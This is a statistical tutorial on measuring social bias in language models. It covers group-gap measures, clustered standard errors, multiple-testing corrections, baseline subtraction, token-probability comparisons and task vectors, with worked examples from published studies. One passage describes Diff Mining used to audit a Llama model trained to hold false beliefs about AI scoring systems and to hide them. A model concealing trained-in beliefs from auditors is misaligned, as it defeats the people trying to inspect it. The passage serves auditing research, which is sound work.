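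The choice of measure can change which model looks more biased. LLaMA 13B wrote 20 negative sentences after "We are" and 141 after "They are", which gives an odds ratio of 7.9 and a gap of 12.1 percentage points. OPT-IML 30B wrote 197 and 383, which gives a lower odds ratio (2.6) but a larger gap (18.6 points). LLaMA's odds ratio is so high mainly because it wrote so few negative sentences after "We are".

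Hu and colleagues scored sentiment in ten other ways, and the results broadly agreed with the main ones. They also controlled for the topic of each sentence in 51 models. After this, 44 models still favored "us" and 37 were still more negative about "them". It isn't clear that topic should be controlled for, because if a model tends to bring up crime after "They are", that choice of topic may be part of how it portrays outsiders.

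The filtering is a bigger concern. Hu and colleagues removed very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another, which discarded between 40% and 70% of the raw output. The filter often removed more "We are" sentences than "They are" sentences. For the model J2-Jumbo-Instruct, it kept 8% of the "We are" sentences and 41% of the "They are" sentences. Because the filter drops repeated sentences, the results describe the variety of things the models wrote more than how often they wrote them.

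"They" also doesn't always refer to an outgroup, since a sentence that begins "They are" can be about shoes. Hu and colleagues checked whether people write the same way by taking sentences with the same two openings from four large web-text collections of the kind used for pretraining. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher after "They are". The models' tendency therefore resembles one in their training material, whatever "they" refers to.

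Hu and colleagues report that 44 models did not differ significantly from the human average on positive sentences, and 42 did not on negative ones. This only means that 2,000 sentences per model weren't enough to show a difference. When they combined all the models in the preprint and compared them with the web text, both biases were significantly larger in the models, with odds ratios of 1.89 and 2.09, compared with about 1.65 on both measures for the web text. They later found that fine-tuning on partisan tweets greatly increased both biases.

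### The standard error of a gap

The standard error of a gap estimates how much the gap would typically vary if the analyst repeated the sampling. For two shares from independent texts, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

Suppose 20% of 500 texts about one group are negative, compared with 14% of 500 texts about another. The gap is 6 points, and the standard error is

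$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{500} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{500}} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.4 to 10.6 points. The data therefore suggest that a real gap exists, but it could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. For mean scores, the formula is the same except that the variance of each group's scores replaces *p*(1 − *p*).

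Halving the standard error requires four times as many texts. An analyst can calculate how many are needed before generating any, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a tool for this kind of calculation. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 14% requires about 610 independent texts per group. The same chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 14% requires about 2,300 per group.

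These intervals cover only the randomness of sampling, not the scorer's errors.

### Why 100 texts from one template are not 100 separate tests

The 500 texts in the example would usually come from a few templates, perhaps 100 from each of five. Texts from the same template tend to have similar scores. Another 100 texts from one template would improve the estimate for that template but wouldn't show how the model would respond to others.

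Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of texts per template, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of texts from the same template. With 100 texts per template, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. The 500 texts then estimate one group's mean about as precisely as 84 independent texts would.

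The loss can be smaller for a gap if both groups use the same templates. A template that makes every text gloomier lowers both means equally, so its effect cancels. What matters is how much the gap itself varies from template to template. The simplest way to account for this is to calculate a gap for each template and treat those gaps as the data. With $d_k$ as the gap for template *k*, and $\bar{d}$ as their average over *K* templates,

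$$\text{SE}(\bar{d}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (d_k - \bar{d})^2}{K(K-1)}}$$

Suppose the five templates give gaps of 18, 11, 5, 0 and −4 points. The average is still 6, but the standard error is now 3.9. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of about two, so it runs from −4.9 to 16.9. This interval includes zero, so the same texts no longer provide evidence of a general bias.

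The interval from 1.4 to 10.6 is fine if the analyst only wants to describe the model's answers to these five templates, but the analyst needs the wider one if the templates stand for all the ways someone might ask about the groups. Most published claims about a model's bias are general in this way. The same reasoning applies to the words that name a group. Wald and Pfahler use only two words for Christians, and generating more texts from those two doesn't show how the results would vary with other words.

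*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how similar the scores within each cluster are. But these tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the standard intervals can fail for clustered questions in small datasets, and proposes a Bayesian model that includes the clusters instead. Studies of generated text benefit more from 50 templates with ten sampled texts each than from five templates with 100 each.

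Models can be clusters too. Hu and colleagues' combined odds ratio for 56 models was 1.93 (95% interval 1.89 to 1.98), but the individual models' odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 2.64. Their combined regression allowed each model its own overall rate of positive sentences but assumed the same odds ratio for all. The narrow interval is therefore little guide to the odds ratio of a 57th model, especially since the 56 came from just 13 families.

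### A wide interval from 6,000 texts

Raj and colleagues' test of regard shows how much clustering can matter. They sampled 100 texts from each of the 60 prompts from 2019, or 6,000 in all. Llama 3.1 8B wrote negative text 10.70% of the time normally and 5.55% when the prompt included instructions for countering stereotypes. The reduction was 5.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 10.55.

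If all the texts were independent, the interval would be only about one point either way. Raj and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new datasets from the original with replacement and recalculates the result each time. They don't say whether they redrew single texts or whole prompts for this test. Redrawing single texts would have produced a narrow interval, so they probably redrew whole prompts, which is the better choice for a general claim. The actual interval is about as wide as one from 220 independent texts per condition.

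It is so wide because the effect of the instructions varied greatly between prompts. In openings about how others see someone, negative texts about Black people fell from 34.2% to 1.0%. In openings about jobs, negative texts about women rose from 0% to 7.2%. Overall, negative texts became 14.3 points less common in the first kind of opening and 4.0 points more common in the second, so the average reduction of 5.15 points is a poor estimate of the effect on either.

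The instructions also didn't make the model treat the groups more equally. Raj and colleagues measured the gaps within three pairs (Black and White, men and women, gay and straight) and averaged their sizes, ignoring the signs. For openings about how others see someone, this average was 8.9 points before and 9.0 after. The individual gaps changed a great deal, however:

| Gap in negative texts, in percentage points | Normal prompt | With instructions |
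|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 22.4 | −8.0 |
| Men minus women | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Gay minus straight | −1.8 | −15.0 |

The bias against Black people had reversed, and straight people were now portrayed much worse than gay people. Someone who saw only the average would think the instructions had no effect on the gaps.

### Testing many gaps at once

Comparing every pair among 15 groups takes 105 tests. If the model treated all the groups the same, about five tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level, so an analyst who looked for the largest gap would almost always find an apparent bias to report.

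The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Hu and colleagues ran 112 tests, two for each of the 56 models, and so required a p-value below 0.0004. *evalci* offers two less strict methods. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

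Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. One of them is significant after a Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and four after Benjamini-Hochberg. The 6-point gap in the earlier example would have a p-value of about 0.011 if its texts were independent. That would be reasonable evidence if it were the only comparison, but not if it were the largest of 105 gaps.

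Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for gaps to investigate further, while Holm is better when a single false claim of bias would do serious harm. Either correction has to cover every comparison the analyst made, including unreported ones with other scorers or subsets of prompts. Neither compensates for standard errors that ignore clustering, which make the p-values too small before any correction is applied.

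A strict threshold makes real gaps easier to miss. Hu and colleagues list BLOOM 560M among the six models that did not show hostility to outgroups, but it wrote 133 negative sentences after "They are" and 87 after "We are". The p-value was about 0.002, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.18 to 2.10. This evidence is too weak to pass a threshold designed for 112 tests, but that doesn't show the model was unbiased.

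## Subtracting the baseline model's scores

A fine-tuned model may have inherited part of a group gap from its baseline model. To remove that part, an analyst subtracts the baseline model's scores on the same prompts. For a single target *g*, the result is the shift, which is the fine-tuned model's mean score minus the baseline model's:

$$\Delta(g) = \bar{s}_F(g) - \bar{s}_0(g)$$

Here *F* stands for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the baseline model. For two targets, the result is the difference of gaps, which is the fine-tuned model's group gap minus the baseline model's. It also equals the difference between the two shifts:

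$$D(A,B) = G_F(A,B) - G_0(A,B) = \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

Suppose a baseline model scores Christians 0.10 above Muslims, and a fine-tuned model scores them 0.25 above. The inherited bias is 0.10, and the difference between the two gaps is 0.15.

### Shared language, different opinions

Susaiyah, Pandya and Härmä (2023), in *Opinion Mining Using Population-Tuned Generative Language Models*, explain why such a subtraction might isolate opinions. They wanted to replace questionnaires with models fine-tuned on a population's writing. They treat a language model as having two parts. The linguistic part, *L*, covers grammar, usage and beliefs that everyone shares, such as that an apple is a fruit. The other part, *O*, covers opinions. A model trained on the writing of population *A* and one trained on the writing of a general population *T* have the same *L*:

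$$M_A = (L, O_A), \qquad M_T = (L, O_T)$$

Subtracting one model from the other would therefore leave only the difference in opinions:

$$M_A - M_T = (0,\; O_A - O_T)$$

Nobody knows how to do this directly, because a model's weights don't come in two labelled sets. Susaiyah and colleagues consider language models too non-linear and too hard to interpret for it, so they compare what the two models write:

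1. Choose a prompt, such as "apples are bigger than".
2. Sample *N* texts from each model.
3. Run a classifier that marks which items on a list, such as pears or grapes, each text mentions.
4. For each item *c*, count the texts that mention it, giving $n_A(c)$ for the fine-tuned model and $n_T(c)$ for the general one.
5. Report *c* as an opinion of population *A* if

$$n_A(c) - n_T(c) \geq \theta$$

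If 140 of 1,000 texts from the fine-tuned model mention pears, compared with 20 from the general model, the difference is 120. If that is at least the cut-off θ, the program joins the prompt to the item and reports that population *A* thinks apples are bigger than pears. The method assigns higher confidence to opinions with larger differences.

The analyst has to choose θ, and sampling error offers a lower limit. If the shares of texts that mention an item are $p_A$ and $p_T$, the standard error of the difference in counts is

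$$\sqrt{N\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_T(1-p_T)\right]}$$

For counts of 30 and 20 in 1,000 texts, the standard error of the difference is about 7. A difference of 10 could easily be chance, so the cut-off θ should be at least 14, which is two standard errors. A search through hundreds of items needs a higher cut-off, as the 105 group gaps do, because more comparisons produce more large differences by chance.

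### Planting an opinion and recovering it

To test the idea, Susaiyah and colleagues inserted opinions that nobody holds into about 300,000 restaurant reviews. They replaced foods that the reviews criticized with American cities, and foods that the reviews praised with large companies. "Their beef was juicy" could become "their ICICI Bank was juicy", and one altered complaint read "The Altoona was dry." They fine-tuned three small models on the altered reviews: GPT-2, Meta's OPT and a version of GPT-Neo about a tenth the size of the one Wald and Pfahler used. They kept a fifth of the city and company names out of the fine-tuning text.

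They then gave the models three positive prompts, such as "we just love", and three negative ones, such as "awful stuff", and counted the cities and companies in 1,000 texts per prompt. Adding up their counts gives the share of these mentions that were cities:

| Fine-tuned model | After positive prompts | After negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-2 | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-Neo | 32% | 52% |

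In the fine-tuning text, these shares were 0% and 100%. All three models learned the direction of the planted opinion, but only OPT came close to matching its strength. After "awful stuff", GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mentioned companies more often than cities, and their texts were slightly positive on average. They seem to have kept writing favorable reviews despite the prompt.

The counts also show a weakness in the threshold rule. After "I like very much", the fine-tuned OPT mentioned cities 121 times and companies 250 times, while the original OPT mentioned each once. Unless θ is above 120, applying the rule leads to the conclusion that the reviewers like cities, which is the opposite of the opinion in the fine-tuning text. Cities pass the threshold because the fine-tuned model mentions them constantly, and the rule can't distinguish a population that likes something from one that often talks about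 it. Comparing opposite prompts helps, since the same model mentioned cities 759 times after "it is really bad".

#### Names the models had not seen

Susaiyah and colleagues also prompted GPT-2 with names they had kept out of the fine-tuning text, to see whether it had learned an attitude towards cities and companies in general. They scored its texts with TextBlob, a sentiment scorer with a scale from −1 to +1. Averaging the scores they list for six companies and six cities gives:

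| Unseen names | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Original GPT-2 | Shift | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.240 | 0.054 | +0.187 | 0.07 to 0.30 |
| Cities | 0.084 | 0.099 | −0.015 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The intervals treat the six names in each row as a random sample. Scores rose for all six companies, by between 0.029 (Air France-KLM) and 0.364 (Motorola Solutions). They rose for three of the cities and fell for the other three. Susaiyah and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model wrote significantly less positively about unseen cities than about unseen companies, and conclude that it had extended both opinions to new names. The shifts support that conclusion for companies but not for cities.

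Still, the dislike of cities may have spread without showing up in the shift. Restaurant reviews are often cheerful, and fine-tuning on them could have made GPT-2 more positive about everything. If it added 0.09 to every score, the cities' shift of −0.015 would combine that rise with a fall of about 0.10. The difference of gaps, which removes any change common to both groups, is 0.187 − (−0.015) = 0.20. It shows that companies' scores rose relative to cities', but not whether the model learned to like companies, dislike cities or both. A control fine-tune on the original reviews could help determine which.

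#### Planting weaker opinions

In another test, Susaiyah and colleagues varied the strength of the planted opinion. At a setting of *p*%, companies replaced the food in *p*% of the positive reviews and cities in the rest, while the negative reviews had the opposite mix. As *p* rises, text about companies should become more positive and text about cities more negative. These are the correlations between *p* and the sentiment of the generated text:

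| Model | Companies, seen | Companies, unseen | Cities, seen | Cities, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sign | + | + | − | − |
| GPT-2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | −0.91 | 0.64 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.91 | 0.88 | −0.76 | 0.72 |
| OPT | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.87 | 0.49 |

The scores followed the planted proportion well for names in the fine-tuning text, but all three correlations have the wrong sign for unseen cities. GPT-2's scores for those cities barely varied, so its positive correlation may mean little, but there is no evidence here that the planted dislike extended to them. Susaiyah and colleagues suggest that cities and companies were unevenly represented in the fine-tuning text, and that GPT-2's pretraining data may have contained too little about many of the cities.

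An analyst can't convert a score into a percentage of a population, even when the correlation is high. GPT-Neo and OPT separated the extreme settings but were inconsistent in between, so a medium shift in their text isn't reliable evidence of a medium-sized majority.

### Parliament, Plato and scripture

Susaiyah and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on four real collections: European Parliament debates, the works of Plato, the Bible and the Bhagavad Gita. They used prompts such as "I believe in" and "I do not trust in", extracted keywords from the texts and compared the sentiment around each keyword. The Parliament model was more positive than the original GPT-2 about the earth, which they partly attribute to climate debates. The Plato model was more positive about children.

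They also automated the search. Their program tested 20,000 possible statements from 389,000 rows of data and found 11,960 of them statistically significant. Some of these compared fine-tuned models with the original GPT-2. For example, the sentiment for "children" fell from 0.11 before fine-tuning to 0.05 in the Bible model, which the program reported as 58.58% lower. It reported a change from −0.09 to 0.01 for "fear" as a 114.45% increase. Percentages make little sense for a score that can be zero or negative, and the absolute changes of −0.06 and +0.10 are much clearer.

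Unlike the restaurant test, this demonstration had no known answer, and Susaiyah and colleagues did not check the statements against the books. One text from their Gita model mentions Tiberius and Ephesus, which do not appear in the Gita, and ends with "(KJV)", the abbreviation for the King James Version of the Bible. Fine-tuning on one scripture seems to have made GPT-2 draw on other religious writing from its pretraining. The shift can therefore include attitudes that the baseline model had already learned and that fine-tuning only made more prominent.

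### Christians and Muslims in six forums

Wald and Pfahler report the mean sentiment of GPT-Neo and its six fine-tuned versions for each group, which makes it possible to do the subtraction for real communities. Christians and Muslims are a good pair to compare because the full keyword list has three matching terms for each: "Christian", "Christians" and "Christianity", and "Muslim", "Muslims" and "Islam". In this table, the first two columns of numbers are the scores that Wald and Pfahler report, and the last two are subtractions from those scores:

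| Model | Christians | Muslims | Group gap | Difference of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (baseline) | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 | – |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 | +0.106 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.137 | +0.007 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.038 | −0.092 |
| Ummah (Muslim forum) | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 | −0.099 |
| COVID | 0.012 | −0.013 | 0.025 | −0.105 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 | −0.123 |

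NoNewNormal was a Reddit forum for people who opposed pandemic restrictions. Wald and Pfahler call the model fine-tuned on its posts "clearly positively biased towards Christianity". That is a fair description of the model's text, but GPT-Neo already had a gap of 0.130 before fine-tuning. The gap then grew by only 0.007, so it is not evidence that the forum's members favored Christians over Muslims.

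The forum's gloomy subject lowered the sentiment scores of all 15 groups, which fell by an average of 0.203 from their scores in GPT-Neo. The score for Muslims fell by 0.188, from 0.170 to −0.018, which was slightly less than average and close to the fall of 0.181 for Christians. Without the other groups' scores for comparison, the fall for Muslims would look like the result of a forum full of hostility to them.

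The same model does have a gap that GPT-Neo's bias doesn't fully explain. It scored Christians 0.147 above Jews, while GPT-Neo scored them 0.064 above. The difference of 0.083 is the largest increase among the six models. This fits Wald and Pfahler's observation that the NoNewNormal model showed more anti-Jewish bias than any other. Their keywords for Christians and Jews don't match, but the subtraction removes the effect of that mismatch if it is the same in both models.

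ChristianChat's gap between Christians and Muslims grew by 0.106, mostly because the score for text about Muslims fell by 0.090. The score for text about Christians rose by 0.016. A general change in tone probably doesn't explain this, because the average score across all 15 groups fell by only 0.021.

The gap shrank by 0.099 in the Ummah model. It shrank by about as much in the models of the cryptocurrency, COVID and WallStreetBets forums, whose members had no obvious reason to favor Muslims. Fine-tuning on forum posts may narrow this gap whatever the posts say about religion, so the Ummah result is weak evidence that Muslims on that forum write more warmly about Muslims. The gap clearly grew only in the ChristianChat model.

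### The uncertainty of a difference of gaps

A difference of gaps uses four sampled means instead of two, so it has more sampling error. If every mean comes from *n* independent texts whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \sqrt{2}\;\text{SE}(G) \approx 1.41\;\text{SE}(G)$$

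An analyst needs twice as many texts per group from each model to estimate the difference between two models' gaps as precisely as a single model's gap. Because there are two models, the total is four times as many texts.

Wald and Pfahler give no standard errors, but they can be estimated roughly. Three keywords, six templates and 50 texts per prompt make at most 900 texts for each religious group from each model. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the texts were independent, the standard error would be 0.024 for a gap and 0.033 for a difference of gaps. NoNewNormal's +0.007 would be well under one standard error from zero, while ChristianChat's +0.106 would be more than three. If texts from the same prompt had a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect would raise the standard error for a difference of gaps to about 0.062. ChristianChat's result would then be only 1.7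 standard errors from zero, too little to rule out chance.

All six differences also rely on the same estimate of GPT-Neo's gap. If the true gap were 0.08 instead of 0.130, every difference in the table would be 0.05 higher. Part of the narrowing in four of the forums could therefore come from chance variation in the one sample of baseline texts. Reducing this error by generating more baseline texts takes little extra computation, because the same texts are used in every comparison. With four times as many texts from the baseline model as from each fine-tuned model, the standard error of a difference of gaps is 1.12 times that of one fine-tuned model's gap.

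Comparing communities with each other doesn't require the baseline, because GPT-Neo's score cancels. The difference between ChristianChat and Ummah is 0.106 − (−0.099) = 0.205, the same as the difference between their group gaps, 0.236 − 0.031. Wald and Pfahler attribute the differences between their fine-tuned models to the datasets, since nothing else differed. However, chance in sampling and training can also produce differences. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that repeating a fine-tune with a new random seed can change a model's bias scores.

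#### Matching the two models prompt by prompt

The factor of 1.41 applies to the randomness of sampling. Variation between templates can behave quite differently, because the two models often react to a template in the same way. Suppose the five template gaps in the earlier example came from a fine-tuned model. This table adds invented gaps for its baseline model, in percentage points:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard error |
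|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the fine-tuned model | 18 | 11 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Gap in the baseline model | 13 | 9 | 1 | −2 | −6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Difference of gaps | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

Neither model's average gap is distinguishable from zero, but fine-tuning widened the gap on all five templates, so the difference between the two gaps has a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.8 points. An analyst who combined the two standard errors as if the models had answered unrelated prompts would get a standard error of 5.2 for the difference instead of 0.6 and miss the change.

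*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) uses matched differences like these to audit job-recommendation models that turn text into lists of numbers rather than generate text. For each of 28 professions, the study subtracts the base model's bias score from the fine-tuned model's. In one comparison, the average difference was −0.0122, with a 95% interval from −0.0281 to 0.0024. The interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning reduced the bias.

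### What the subtraction assumes

**Additivity.** The subtraction treats the fine-tuned model's score as the baseline score plus whatever fine-tuning added. A more general description lets fine-tuning preserve only a fraction *r* of the baseline attitude:

$$\bar{s}_F(g) = r\,\bar{s}_0(g) + t + o(g)$$

Here *t* is the general change in tone and *o*(*g*) is the effect of what the fine-tuning text says about target *g*. The shift then includes *t*, which is why it misled in the NoNewNormal example. The difference of gaps removes *t* and leaves

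$$D(A,B) = o(A) - o(B) - (1-r)\,G_0(A,B)$$

If *r* = 1, the last term disappears and the difference of gaps measures what the model learned from the text. If *r* is less than 1, the subtraction removes more than the model kept from the baseline. With *r* = 0.25, fine-tuning on a forum that never mentioned religion would reduce GPT-Neo's Christian–Muslim gap by 0.75 × 0.130 = 0.098. The gap shrank by about that much in the Ummah, cryptocurrency and COVID models.

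The same possibility weakens the conclusion about NoNewNormal. If only a quarter of GPT-Neo's gap remained after fine-tuning, that part would be 0.033, and the posts would have contributed the other 0.105. The baseline model had a gap of the same size, so the raw gap can't be used as evidence about the forum. But the table can't show that the fine-tuned model's gap was carried over from the baseline.

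The value of *r* may not always be 1. Wald and Pfahler warn that fine-tuning may amplify a bias from pretraining even when the new text doesn't contain it, and they cite research in which small, carefully chosen datasets reduced such biases. A control fine-tune would have the same losses and changes in tone, so some researchers use one as the comparison, as in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026).

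Subtracting the baseline model's scores requires that a difference of a given size mean the same thing in both models' texts. Suppose a baseline model writes negatively about Christians 2% of the time and about Muslims 4% of the time, and a fine-tuned model does so 20% and 40% of the time. The gap has grown from 2 points to 20, but both models are twice as likely to be negative about Muslims as about Christians. Whether fine-tuning increased the bias therefore depends on whether the analyst subtracts or divides. Reporting all four percentages lets readers make both comparisons.

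Scores can also level off, so two versions of a model can have similar scores even if one had more harmful training. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made increasingly harmful versions of three models. For one of them, Mistral, the toxicity of the generated text levelled off among the more harmful versions.

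Jeliński and colleagues' main method instead subtracts a measure of how strongly a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, associate a group with positive or negative descriptions. Fine-tuning rearranges these numbers, so subtracting them directly would be misleading. The method therefore describes each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 reference sentences inside the same model, and compares those similarities across models. The resulting shift correlated with the change in the models' output bias in 15 of 18 tests.

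A shift in sentiment, like any score with the baseline subtracted, measures only change relative to the baseline model. If the baseline model insults a group and the fine-tuned model insults it just as much, the shift is zero.

Even when both models get the same prompts, they may not be doing the same task. Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned their models with a special token that separates a post from the comment below it. The base model, GPT-Neo, was not trained on that token, so including it in the prompt would not signal to GPT-Neo that a reply should follow. Without the token, GPT-Neo might continue the post. Some of the difference between the models may therefore arise because one answers the post while the other continues it. An analyst can reduce this problem by putting a few neutral posts and replies before the prompt for both models, which gives the base model a pattern to follow.

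The baseline should be the exact model that the researchers fine-tuned. GPT-Neo meets this condition for all six forums, but two comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* do not. They measure fine-tuned versions of a large model against a smaller base model from the same family, so the differences combine the effects of fine-tuning and model size, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers can easily pick the wrong baseline by accident because developers often release several models under almost the same name.

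### Comparing token probabilities

Instead of sampling texts and subtracting their scores, an analyst can compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same next token. After the opening *x*, the ratio for token *v* is

$$\frac{p_F(v \mid x)}{p_0(v \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example, a base model gave "friendly" a probability of 0.06 after "The new neighbour is", and "loud" a probability of 0.03. If a fine-tuned model reverses these values, the ratio of fine-tuned to base probability is 0.5 for "friendly" and 2 for "loud". The base model is twice as likely to write "friendly" as "loud", and the fine-tuned model is half as likely, so fine-tuning has shifted the balance towards "loud" by a factor of four. Calculating this factor for each of two groups and comparing the results gives a counterpart to the difference of gaps.

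These probabilities have no sampling error for a given prompt, and they can show changes in outputs too rare to appear in a sample. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a slur from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, an analyst who draws 1,000 texts from each model will probably never see the slur, but comparing the probabilities shows a tenfold increase. The approach requires access to both models' probabilities, and results can still differ between prompts.

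*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) uses this comparison to find out what a fine-tuned model learned when researchers don't know what to ask about. The method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts and subtracts their logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, at each position. Within a position, this difference ranks tokens in the same order as the probability ratio. The method then takes the 100 tokens that rose most at each position and finds which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model fine-tuned on baking documents may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text.

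Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained this model to believe 52 false claims about AI scoring systems, such as that these systems prefer recipes with chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The choice of text mattered, since a belief about color words in Spanish answers surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual text.

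Like the threshold rule, this list shows more about which topics a model brings up than about the opinions it expresses on them. The planted belief about Kotlin was that scoring systems penalize one of the language's features, but a belief that they reward that feature could have raised the same token. The list can also reflect the style of the fine-tuning documents. In another model, one cluster of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. The method is useful for choosing targets, which the analyst can then put into prompts and score. It requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

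An analyst can also exaggerate the difference between the models and sample from the result. One version gives each token a probability proportional to

$$p_F(v \mid x)\left(\frac{p_F(v \mid x)}{p_0(v \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

At α = 0 this is the fine-tuned model. At α = 1, "loud" becomes eight times as likely as "friendly" in the example, instead of twice. Rare changes then show up after fewer samples, but Kocher and colleagues note that a change may need so much amplification that the text stops making sense. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model, to reveal failures that fine-tuning had suppressed. It also reports that the same α produces changes of different sizes in different fine-tuned models. Amplified texts are therefore useful for finding an attitude but not for measuring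 it, and scores from two amplified forum models wouldn't be comparable.

### Subtracting the weights

Susaiyah and colleagues thought direct subtraction impractical, but a few months earlier Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had shown that subtracting two models' weights can be useful. They call the result a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_F - \theta_0$$

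Each θ is the full list of a model's weights. Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Adding λτ with λ between 0 and 1 applies part of the fine-tuning, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, took the task vector and subtracted it from the original model, with a scaling factor that they tuned. They sampled 1,000 texts from each version and measured toxicity with Detoxify. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text:

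| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random vector changed nothing, so the improvement came from the direction of the task vector and not just from disturbing the weights. Subtracting the task vector also reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on polite comments did, and it damaged the model's predictions less.

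Other researchers have applied the idea to social bias. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model to be biased, then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025), Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues made a separate task vector from the data about each group and combined them. They found that adjusting the vectors' scale could reduce unequal treatment while keeping accuracy competitive. However, they tested text and image classifiers, such as hate speech detectors, so their results don't show how such edits would affect what a model writes about each group.

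A task vector is one whole model subtracted from another, as in the equation of Susaiyah and colleagues, but the linguistic part doesn't cancel. Fine-tuning on a forum changes a model's slang, topics and reply length as well as its opinions, and the task vector contains all of these changes together. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, say that weight differences are not generally interpretable. They trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed, and the descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept tests. An analyst might learn from such a description that a model has become hostile to a group, but would still have to prompt both models and score what they write to measure the size of the change.

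## Testing whether the difference reflects the fine-tuning text

The number left after the subtraction should describe what the model learned from its fine-tuning text, but it could also reflect a weakened inherited bias or a change in the model's tone. Researchers have therefore tested the approach in cases where they know what the answer should be. Susaiyah and colleagues planted opinions in restaurant reviews. Others have compared models of political communities with a survey, deleted particular opinions from the training text, or mixed two groups' opinions in known proportions.

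### Predicting a survey from tweets

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. They counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They trained each copy for ten passes through 4.7 million tweets from January 2019 to 10 April 2020.

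In a national election survey that began on that last day, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. Each model generated 1,000 texts for each of the 30 targets, and a sentiment classifier built for tweets scored every text −1, 0 or 1. If the Democratic model had the higher average, the prediction was that Democrats in the survey would rate the target higher. Always predicting "Democrats" would have been right for 21 of the 30 targets, or 70%.

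| Method, with its best prompt or keywords | Accuracy | Targets correct, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2, told which party it belongs to | 77.3% | 23.2 |
| GPT-2's design trained from scratch on the tweets | 90.7% | 27.2 |
| Keyword search of the tweets | 93.3% | 28 |
| GPT-3 Curie, told which party it belongs to | 93.3% | 28 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.3% | 29.2 |

The GPT-2 rows are averages over five runs. The keyword search found each party's tweets that mentioned the target and averaged their sentiment, without using a language model.

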